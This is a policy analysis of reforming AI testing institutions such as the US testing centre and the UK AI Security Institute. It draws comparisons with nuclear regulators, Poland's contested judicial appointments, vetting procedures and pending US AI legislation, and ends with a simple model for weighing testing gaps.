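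The case of the British AI Security Institute supports the argument from expertise. A new body with new tests would have had to restart the institute's record of models' hacking skills. But when the prime minister moved the institute to another department in July 2026, its scientists and records could move with it. The need for expertise is therefore a reason to keep the team and its files together, but has little bearing on which minister they answer to. That need can also favour keeping people whose attitudes need to change, as the inquiry into Three Mile Island found at the US nuclear regulator.

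The argument for restraint is that the harm from replacing staff adds up over several changes of government. Suppose power changes hands every four years and a new chief scientist needs two years to recruit and train a team. If each government replaces the team, the institution works properly only half the time. People also have a reason to keep quiet if they expect to lose their jobs for disagreeing. The remaining members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, have seen President Trump dismiss a colleague, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such dismissals easier.

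However, if the next president shows restraint and leaves Trump's appointees in place, Trump will have gained by dismissing their predecessors, while removing them would give her own successor an excuse to remove hers. She could reduce the harm by removing only those who fail a test she would accept for her own appointees.

### Three arguments for replacing it

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
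|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | An institution deserves obedience or support because it does the job it exists to do. This one has persistently betrayed that purpose. | Nobody owes it obedience or support any longer. |
| Elected mandate | Voters choose a government to direct public bodies. The new leaders won the election. | The new leaders may replace the institution. |
| Public trust | An institution needs public trust to work. People won't trust a body they associate with a failure. | Reformers should make a visible break with the old body. |

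Japan's old nuclear agency fits the argument from betrayal. Its purpose was safety, but it repeatedly gave way to the companies it oversaw. This failure of integrity exposed people near the plant to serious danger. An independent regulator was also a feasible alternative, although switching to one was expensive because so many reactors stood idle.

The conclusion still goes too far. If a power company had decided that the agency was illegitimate and ignored its remaining rules, people living nearby would have been in more danger. The betrayal gave parliament a reason to replace the agency, but the companies still had to obey safety rules in the meantime.

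The US testing centre has stopped publishing its assessments, which counts against its legitimacy under Buchanan and Keohane's standard if it continues. But officials outside the centre ordered the halt, and they could give a new body the same order. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", which is assuming that an institution must do something merely because it could and nobody else does. The commerce secretary dropped discrimination from the centre's duties in 2025, so critics of that gap should have blamed him rather than the staff.

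The argument from public trust depends on what people believe, so a regulator can satisfy it without improving anything. After Deepwater Horizon, the US Interior Department renamed its drilling regulator within two months and kept the staff. The regulator didn't have reliable records of whether companies had corrected safety violations until 2014. The new name was a public acknowledgement of the failure, but during those years it was poor evidence that inspections had improved. A visible break is more useful when it comes with something people can check, such as published inspection results, because otherwise the successor may gain trust it hasn't earned.

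### Whether a mandate also defends the damage

The mandate argument also applies to the changes reformers want to reverse. Trump won the 2024 election, and his commerce secretary lawfully rewrote the testing centre's duties the next year. If a president elected in 2028 restored them, she would rely on the same kind of authority, so she couldn't claim that winning an election justifies the restoration while denying that it justified the original change.

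A mandate gives a president the right to decide, but it isn't evidence that her decision is good. To argue that the restoration was better than the change it reversed, the new president would have to appeal to results, which Scharpf calls output. She might show that the centre had missed a danger after its duties shrank, or that the earlier tests had led companies to fix serious faults. Her opponents could reply with evidence that the tests had delayed useful products without preventing any harm.

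Elections also work better as a check on the government when voters can find out what it has done, so a mandate supports narrower testing more readily than it supports the halt in publication. Testing less may be a mistake, but voters can see that choice and reverse it. If the government hides the results, voters lose some of the evidence they need to judge it.

More than one body can claim a mandate. Congress is elected too, and a president can't abolish an agency it created by statute just by pointing to his own election victory. In Poland, an elected parliament and an elected president have long disagreed about how to repair the courts.

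### Poland's irregularly appointed judges

Poland's National Council of the Judiciary nominates the country's judges. Until 2018, judges elected 15 of its 25 members. The nationalist Law and Justice party then passed a law that let the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, choose those 15 and that ended the sitting members' terms early. Polish and European courts later found that the new council lacked independence. *Restoring the Integrity of Judicial Appointments* (Szwed, 2024) reports that judges appointed with the new council's participation came to make up about a quarter of the judiciary.

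In 2020 Poland's Supreme Court held that its own proceedings were invalid if improperly appointed judges had taken part. For proceedings in lower courts, it required an assessment of whether the flawed appointment had affected the judge's independence. After Law and Justice lost power following the October 2023 election, Donald Tusk's government had to decide what to do about the judges and their rulings.

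Iustitia, an association of judges, proposed treating the appointments as ineffective. Most of the judges would return to their earlier jobs, and the state would hold new competitions for the posts, with exceptions for some people early in their careers. Promoted judges could stay in the higher courts for two years in the meantime. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights objected that no court had declared every appointment void. It wanted an independent council to examine each judge, confirm those whom politics had not influenced, and refer the others to the Supreme Court.

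The justice ministry mostly followed Iustitia but divided the judges into three groups. Those just starting out would keep their posts. Those who had actively helped dismantle judicial independence would lose their posts and face disciplinary proceedings. The rest would return to their earlier posts, and could avoid disciplinary charges by returning voluntarily.

The ministry asked for advice from the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional law experts that advises the Council of Europe. The commission replied in October 2024 with *European standards regulating the status of judges*. According to Szwed, it advised that parliament could not cancel all the appointments by statute because, without a court ruling that they were void, this would amount to parliament dismissing judges. It said an independent body should assess the appointments using criteria set beforehand, and judges should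 be able to appeal to a court. The body could group similar cases to save time. The commission also wanted limits on reopening old cases, so that people could rely on most final judgments.

Szwed noted that the commission's advice did not specify the criteria or who should do the grouping, and that a few very large groups would defeat the purpose of individual assessment. He also thought the Polish constitution required more than an appeal, since it says only a court can remove a judge against the judge's will.

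A new Polish bill drafted in November 2025 would have returned about 1,200 judges to earlier posts and made them reapply for their current ones, according to Brussels Signal's *Poland's ombudsman slams PM Tusk government's rule of law bill* (2025). Three months later the Venice Commission broadly supported the bill's aims. Polskie Radio's *Poland's 'neo-judges' crisis* (2026) reports that the commission wanted most affected judges to stay in post until new competitions ended. ENCJ (2026), a European network of judicial councils, summarises the commission's conditions as speed, proportion and judicial safeguards. It also describes a ruling by the European Union's highest court that a flawed appointment does not by itself prove that a judge lacks independence.

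In February 2026 President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice, vetoed a government bill to let judges choose the council's judicial members again. Tusk's coalition lacked the 60 percent of votes needed to override him, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Poland's president vetoes bill restoring courts' independence* (2026). In May the Sejm therefore elected new members under the existing law. Thirteen of the 15 were nominees of the governing parties whom assemblies of judges had first backed, according to the Polish news report *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową. Waldemar Żurek* from TVN24. The coalition thus gave judges a say without breaking a law it disliked, although a later majority could ignore the assemblies.

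The bill on the judges themselves passed the Sejm on 22 October by 231 votes to 200, with six abstentions. Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm za ustawą praworządnościową. Reforma Żurka skazana na weto Karola Nawrockiego* (2026) had already predicted a veto. The bill would have cancelled the council's nominations from 2018 to May 2026 and declared the posts vacant. Judges promoted from other courts would have returned there, though they could have stayed in their current courts until the new competitions ended.

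Nawrocki vetoed this bill too, on 30 November. He objected that it would "divide judges into better and worse" and weaken the president's power to appoint them, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026), which puts the number of judges affected at around 3,000. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, quoted by TVN24, replied that the bill would have stabilised past rulings and removed improperly appointed judges from the Supreme Court, whose hearings were forcing the state to pay compensation.

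### Whether the repair would repeat the wrong

The government's critics could say it was copying its opponents. Law and Justice had used a statute to end the terms of council members who held office lawfully. In *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had violated one member's rights because he couldn't challenge the early end of his term in court. A new statute that emptied thousands of judges' posts at once would use a similar method, and a future majority could cite it when removing judges it disliked. Szwed warned that endorsing such removals could set a dangerous precedent across Europe.

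The two cases differ, however, because the council members had valid terms, whereas the new judges got their posts through a body that courts had found defective. Supporters of the stricter approach also argued that it would be unfair to let the appointees keep their posts when other judges had refused to apply, sometimes facing disciplinary action for opposing the government. That complaint is reasonable against an ambitious judge who sought promotion with political help, but much weaker against a trainee who needed a first permanent post and had no other council to apply to. A single rule can't account for this difference, so even people who consider the appointments illegitimate have good reason to support individual assessment.

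Assessing 3,000 judges individually would take one panel 600 working days at five cases a day. Grouping similar cases or appointing several panels would shorten this. ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, considered it valid to sort the judges into categories.

Insisting on lawful methods can also leave the beneficiaries of an unlawful change in place for years. Three years after the election, Poland still had no general solution. The president's vetoes were part of the reason, but the government was also slow. Liberties (2026), a European network of civil liberties groups, points out that the governing majority didn't draft its main legislation until the end of 2025. Liberties also doubted whether the government's solutions met constitutional standards. The government could have drafted a narrower bill that started with the most clearly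 affected judges, though the delay did not entitle it to ignore a veto.

### Where the comparison with AI institutions fails

Polish judges' rulings settle who owns a house or has custody of a child, so cancelling a judge's appointment can harm people who had no part in it. An AI testing body's reports don't usually settle anyone's legal rights. If a new director doubts an old result, the staff can often run the test again, as long as they still have access to the model. A government can therefore question a testing body's past work with far less disruption, though it will be too late to prevent a release that a bad test allowed.

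Judges also have constitutional protection against removal, but the heads of the American and British testing bodies have no comparable protection. A new minister could replace them without changing the law, which makes it easier both to repair these bodies and to purge them again.

The Polish government could cite court rulings about a specific defect in how judges got their posts. No court has made such a ruling about the heads of the US testing centre. Replacing a lawfully chosen head because someone thinks they were the wrong choice would be an ordinary change of policy and should not be presented as a restoration of legality.

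A company's safety team differs even more from the Polish case. Parliament could not simply take over the judges' powers, but managers are normally entitled to break up a safety team. They can reverse that decision as freely, although replacing the lost skills may take years. Separation of powers does not protect the team's former members, who would have to rely on their contracts, the company's charter or a promise that someone outside the company can enforce.

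### Claims on a company that changes a safety commitment

A founder who feels that a company has betrayed its original purpose has no continuing authority over it without a board seat, voting shares or a contract. A donor to a nonprofit has a better moral claim, because the money was given for a stated purpose. But American law generally leaves enforcement of that purpose to the state attorney general, unless the donor reserved rights. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed because he brought it too late, so it didn't settle how strong a founder's or donor's claim could be.

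The board usually has the clearest legal right to change a safety policy, as Anthropic's board did in February 2026. Critics gain little by appealing to legal continuity, because such a policy binds the company only until the board changes it. Directors still have to respect the company's charter and its stated public purpose. If they change a policy because the facts have changed, they should be able to identify those facts. Their case is weaker if they can cite only the burden of keeping the company's promise.

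Shareholders can claim the votes and information that the law and the charter give them. They can also object if the company misled them, for example by advertising a safeguard it had already abandoned. An openly announced change of policy is different from a false statement. Shareholders' consent gives the change a kind of input legitimacy inside the company, but their voting power depends on how many shares they hold, and the people an unsafe model might harm may hold none.

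Scharpf gives a similar example from the 1990s, when the German central bank's decisions on interest rates could put people in France out of work, although the French had no say in them. Even if those decisions were legitimate in Germany, that did not make them legitimate in France. An AI company's board is in much the same position towards the public, because a unanimous vote of directors and shareholders doesn't mean that the outsiders who bear the risk have consented.

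Until the public makes rules through its legislature, it has few legal rights over a voluntary policy, but it still has a reasonable claim to an explanation. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their most controversial decisions publicly and to help critics respond in time. A company could do this while leaving the decision to its board. It could publish a proposed change, its reasons and the relevant test results a month before the board votes, and answer the main objections.

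The public's claim is stronger if the company used its commitment to avoid regulation. Suppose a company tells legislators that they don't need a law on dangerous models because it has promised to pause if its safeguards fall behind. The legislators drop their bill, and a year later the company abandons the promise. The company may have acted lawfully both times, but the legislators now have a good reason to bring the bill back, since they gave it up because of the promise.

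## Choosing what to keep, move or replace

Someone with the authority to change an institution still has to decide whether to keep, move or replace each of its functions. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a guide for such decisions, *Government Reorganization: Key Questions to Assess Agency Reform Efforts*. Its questions cover a reform's goals, the evidence behind it, the plan for carrying it out and the effect on staff. GAO wrote them for whole agencies whose leaders want the reform to succeed. They need some additions for an AI testing body, because its leaders may want less testing and some of its functions may need different treatment from others.

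### Six steps for each function

The table gives a procedure and the basis for each step. Anything marked "Synthesis" is based on comparing the regulators and companies described so far and does not appear in any single source.

| Step | Question to answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the function | What does someone do, for whom, and what would show that it worked? | GAO asks for goals and outcomes; treating each function separately is synthesis |
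| 2. Find its legal source | Which statute, order, contract or policy supports it, and who can change that document? | Synthesis |
| 3. Locate the fault | Does the problem lie in powers, people, incentives or leadership? | GAO asks for evidence of the problem; the four categories are synthesis |
| 4. List what is hard to recreate | Which staff, security clearances, tests and access to models would take years to replace? | GAO asks about skills and workforce planning; the other items are synthesis |
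| 5. Estimate the gap | For how long would nobody do the work properly, and what would that cost? | GAO asks about costs and about keeping services running |
| 6. Choose and sequence | Should the function stay, change, move or go to a new body, and what has to happen first? | GAO asks for a plan with milestones; the rules for choosing are synthesis |

Tracing a single failure through the institution can help locate the fault. Suppose that a month after its release, a model helps someone break into a hospital's network. If the testers never saw the model, they lacked the power to get it. If they tested it but overlooked the danger, the problem may be their skills. If they noticed the danger but played it down to stay on good terms with the company, their incentives were wrong. If they wrote a clear warning and a senior official buried it, the fault lies in the leadership.

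Moving or replacing an institution helps only if doing so removes the cause of the failure. A new body would have the same problem if it were still under the official who suppressed the warning. Reformers should therefore normally repair a function where it is, and move it when the parent organisation causes the problem, for example by making one director responsible for both selling oil leases and inspecting rigs.

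Reformers can begin with steps that are cheap and easy to undo, such as copying records and renewing access agreements. They should close the old body last, after its successor has tested one of the same models and found at least as many problems.

### How often agencies end, and what a move costs

Studies of US federal bodies differ on how long they last, so reformers may be wrong to assume that a body will survive whatever they do to it. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, about 85 percent, still existed in 1973. David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62 percent of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997.

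Kaufman's and Lewis's figures differ partly because they counted different agencies. Kaufman's survival rate covers organisations that existed in 1923, so it leaves out any agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1950. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, including the short-lived ones. He also found that changes in political control were a major cause of closures. The US testing centre was founded in 2023 and is already under its second president, so Lewis's figure is the better guide to its prospects.

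Both men counted organisations, and neither figure shows how often the work itself ended.

Moving a body costs money even when it survives. In 2019 the Institute for Government estimated that a new British department would cost £15 million to start up and up to another £34 million in lost productivity. A testing body is much smaller and should cost less to move, but a budget that covers only offices and computer systems could still leave out most of the cost.

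### Vetting the staff

If an institution's people are the problem, reformers need a fair way to decide who stays. The UN human rights office described two methods in *Vetting: An Operational Framework* (2006), a guide for countries recovering from conflict.

Under review, employees keep their posts while a panel examines them, and the panel must show that someone is unfit before removing them. Under reappointment, every post becomes vacant, former employees compete with outsiders, and all applicants must show that they are suitable.

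Review is less disruptive and gives employees more protection, but it leaves the institution's size and structure as they were. Reappointment lets reformers change both, so it is better suited to an institution that needs to be rebuilt completely. But it can temporarily leave too few people to do the work, and a new government can misuse it to hire its supporters. Under either method, the UN office wants panels to judge people by their own conduct, tell them the allegations against them and allow an appeal.

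The UN office was thinking of people such as police officers who might have tortured prisoners. Testers who seem too friendly with a company need lighter measures, which could include declaring their past jobs and shareholdings and staying out of tests of a former employer's models. There is no public evidence of misconduct by the US centre's staff, so a full review would be hard to justify there. Making a small team of specialists reapply for their jobs could end the testing, because many of them could earn more at an AI company.

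### What the new Congress can do

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But President Trump can veto their bills (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban on superintelligence, told McQue that Trump might still be persuaded because "he changes his mind every day".

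Any bill the old Congress hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse, along with any committee approval it has received, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The new majorities can do some things without the president. Their committees can demand the centre's unpublished assessments and a list of its access agreements, by subpoena if necessary, although the administration may resist in court. Congress can also attach conditions to annual spending bills. Trump would have to sign those too, but a veto would hold up money for programmes he wants.

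### The procedure applied to the US testing centre

The centre's access to models is probably its hardest asset to recreate. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release from May 2026, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. Sharing such a version is risky, and a company might not do it with an unfamiliar body.

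The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which requires staff with security clearances. NIST had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's new instructions, so a successor might have to negotiate with each company again.

Outsiders would also struggle to copy the centre's methods because, according to NDTV, the centre has revealed little about how it evaluates language models. If the staff left, their replacements would have to rely on whatever notes remained.

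The next table applies the third and sixth steps to the centre's main functions and to two jobs that a federal body could take on.

| Function | Main fault | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Powers: companies can refuse | Keep the team at NIST and give it a legal right of access |
| Access agreements | Powers: the public can't see who has promised what | Keep them, protect them with a savings provision and publish a list |
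| Publishing assessments | Leadership: officials outside the centre ordered the halt, and no law stopped them | Keep the function and add a duty to publish |
| Classified cyber tests | Leadership: nobody has clearly divided the work between agencies | Share the work with the National Security Agency |
| Guidance on discrimination and privacy | Powers: the commerce secretary lawfully dropped the task | Move it to regulators that already enforce those laws, with technical help from NIST |
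| Collecting reports of accidents | Powers: Mehta points out that the centre can't require them | Give it to a new office |
| Licensing private testers | No federal body does this yet | Give it to the same new office |

None of these faults justifies closing the centre. The halt in publication is the most serious recent loss, but a successor body could also be ordered to stop publishing. Licensing belongs with a different body because companies may share less with scientists who can also penalise them.

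The main argument for moving the whole centre is that a standards agency has too little influence. The administration left the centre out of Gold Eagle and gave other agencies much of the work under the June 2026 order. A stronger department might have protected the centre's role. But that department would probably have its own plans for using AI, and the testers would lose time while they moved. Congress could instead guarantee the centre a part in White House decisions, as one current bill would.

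### Four proposals

| Proposal | Who examines models or companies | Power over a release | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The testing centre, by voluntary agreement | None | Approved by a House committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations licensed by a new under secretary | The commerce secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Introduced in July; one of its authors is rewriting it |
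| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | The developer must generally follow the agency's recommendations first | Introduced in November |
| Demis Hassabis's proposal | An industry-led body | Not settled | A suggestion by the head of Google DeepMind, with no bill behind it |

The first of these bills, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would establish the centre in law and keep it at NIST under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The centre could work with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that US law treats as adversaries.

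The bill would do little about the centre's other weaknesses. Testing would stay voluntary, and the director would have no fixed term or removal protection. The director "may" publish an evaluation but need not, so the centre could lawfully stay as silent as it is now. The bill also has no savings provision to keep the existing agreements in force. They might carry over anyway, since the old and new centres both belong to NIST, but one sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

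The bill also stops federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity on the basis of what a company tells the centre about it. This should make companies more candid. But if the centre learned of a danger this way, a regulator would need other evidence of it before acting.

The bill authorises $20 million a year and lets the centre hire up to 15 technical experts on special pay. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient". He proposed $100 million and an end to the hiring cap, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it in a later spending bill.

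The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. It added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that do AI research autonomously, which would restore some attention to models that act on their own. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September and that Obernolte hoped to combine it with others for a vote in December. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that after the election House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before losing their majority. The article gives the centre's funding as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, so the amount may have changed since June.

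#### Licensed private verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would set minimum standards for companies' safety policies, receive reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and license "independent verification organizations". Companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire one of these organizations. It would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

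A company has some influence over a verifier it hires. To counter this, the bill sets conflict-of-interest rules and revokes a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved proves too dangerous. The verifier keeps its licence only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored. Like the second payment scheme that Bova and colleagues studied, this rule penalises a private tester for missing a danger, and it works only if the government has skilled testers of its own.

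An earlier draft gave the licensing job to the testing centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Giving it to the under secretary lets the centre remain a scientific partner for companies. But the under secretary will need the centre's expertise, and the bill gives few details about the new office. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the office is established by one line in the list of definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, and that line sets no term and does not limit dismissal.

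A hostile under secretary could do a lot of damage by raising the size thresholds, which the bill lets the official raise but not lower. The thresholds are supposed to cover every company whose work presents a catastrophic risk, but an official who saw little risk could raise them until few companies qualified. Opponents would then have to challenge that judgement in court.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. These limits would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, but nothing would force a reluctant secretary to act.

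The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, including California's and New York's, possibly before federal checks begin. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first licence was issued immediately afterwards, companies could wait until late August 2028 to hire a verifier. State laws should stay in force until the federal checks have started.

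LegiScan lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's sponsors, but that balance may not last. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of companies that use AI to build new AI. Those changes would probably win over more Democrats, but losing Obernolte would make it harder to find the Republicans needed to override a veto.

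#### Security reviews and an industry-led body

In the compulsory reviews under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency already has classified facilities and staff with clearances, which outside testers often lack. MeriTalk reports that the bill's sponsor, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, cites this lack as one reason outside testers can't replace government reviews.

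However, the developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline. This rule protects companies from endless delay, but an administration that disliked the reviews could prevent them by leaving the review posts empty. The agency is also poorly suited to public reporting. If it took over all testing, the current secrecy around the centre's results might become permanent. It would be better for the agency to handle the classified testing and for the centre to publish what it safely can.

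Hassabis called for an industry-led body after the government temporarily blocked two Anthropic models in June 2026. NDTV compares his idea to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay competitive salaries and wouldn't need a budget from Congress. But the law generally requires brokers to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Without a similar law and supervisor, AI companies could leave the new body or weaken its rules.

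The four proposals mostly cover different functions, so Congress could combine parts of them. The bill on the centre is the best starting point because it keeps the testers together and members of both parties have already voted for it. Adding a savings provision and a duty to publish would fill its worst gaps. Compulsory access would help more than either addition, but Trump's June 2026 order kept access voluntary, so he is more likely to veto that change.

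### When a gap is worth accepting

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how to weigh a break in testing against continued weak testing. Suppose companies release three models a year with a dangerous flaw that a good tester could find. The existing body finds 30 percent of these flaws. A replacement would find none in its first 18 months and 60 percent after that. Reformers care about the next four years, after which a new government might change everything again.

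- Keeping the old body finds 3 × 0.30 × 4 = 3.6 flaws.
- Replacing it finds 3 × 0.60 × 2.5 = 4.5 flaws.

Replacement wins here. In general it finds more flaws if

s × (T − g) > w × T

where s is the share of flaws the successor finds, w is the share the weak body finds, T is the number of years that matter and g is the length of the gap in years. The number of flawed models cancels out, so reformers can compare the options without knowing it.

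With the other numbers unchanged, replacement is the better choice only if the successor finds at least 48 percent of the flaws. If it finds only 40 percent, replacement catches 3.0 flaws and keeping the old body is better. Reformers who promise a much better institution should explain how they will achieve that. If they plan to hire the same people and rely on the same voluntary access, the successor may not reach even 40 percent.

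Comparing the two bodies over a shorter period can also reverse the result. If another government is likely to close the new body after two and a half years, the old body would find 2.25 flaws in that time and the new one only 1.8.

Running both bodies during the changeover would find more flaws than either choice. The old one would find 1.35 flaws in the first 18 months and the new one 4.5 after that, for a total of 5.85. Some of the old staff would leave for the new body, but even if that cut the old body's success rate to 10 percent, the total would be 4.95. This option requires paying for both bodies for 18 months. The calculation treats every flaw as equally harmful, so it would understate the harm of a gap if companies were about to release an unusually dangerous model.

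### Preparing for the next change of leadership

A later government can loosen rules that the current one tightens. Mehta gives an example from finance. In 2023, US officials strengthened the process for identifying firms whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, but in 2026 officials proposed reversing part of that change. Reformers should therefore ask how each safeguard would work under a leader who opposes it.

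A fixed term lets a director serve past an election, but it doesn't prevent dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, and Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, legal protection against dismissal is also unlikely to survive for the leaders of a body with executive power. A law can still limit the damage from a vacancy by having a career scientist automatically become acting head until the government fills the post.

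A duty to publish should be as specific as the consumer bureau's duty to report annually on complaints. A law could require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation within 60 days of the model's release. The centre could leave out details that would help an attacker, but it would have to send the full version to named committees of Congress and state how much it had withheld. The committees could compare the two versions to spot a vague summary.

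Duplicate testers protect against the loss of any one institution. If two testers each find 60 percent of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, together they find 84 percent. The benefit shrinks if they use the same tests, or if a company gives both the same misleading information. GAO's guide tells reformers to look for wasteful duplication, and two identical offices inside the Commerce Department would be hard to defend. A public tester and a private verifier that answer to different people are more useful because no single official can silence both.

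Sunset clauses end a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. They force legislators to review an institution, which is useful when the technology changes quickly and nobody knows whether the design will work. But they also let opponents close the institution by doing nothing. The House bill on the testing centre would expire five years after it became law. If it became law in early 2027, the centre would need a new law by early 2032, and either house or the president could block one.

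The bill's rule protecting companies' confidential information is in the section that would expire, so companies might become less willing to share it as the date approached. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring an independent review in the fourth year and leaving the centre in place unless a new law closed it. A sunset clause is safer for powers that could do harm if they lasted too long, such as the power to suspend a model in an emergency.
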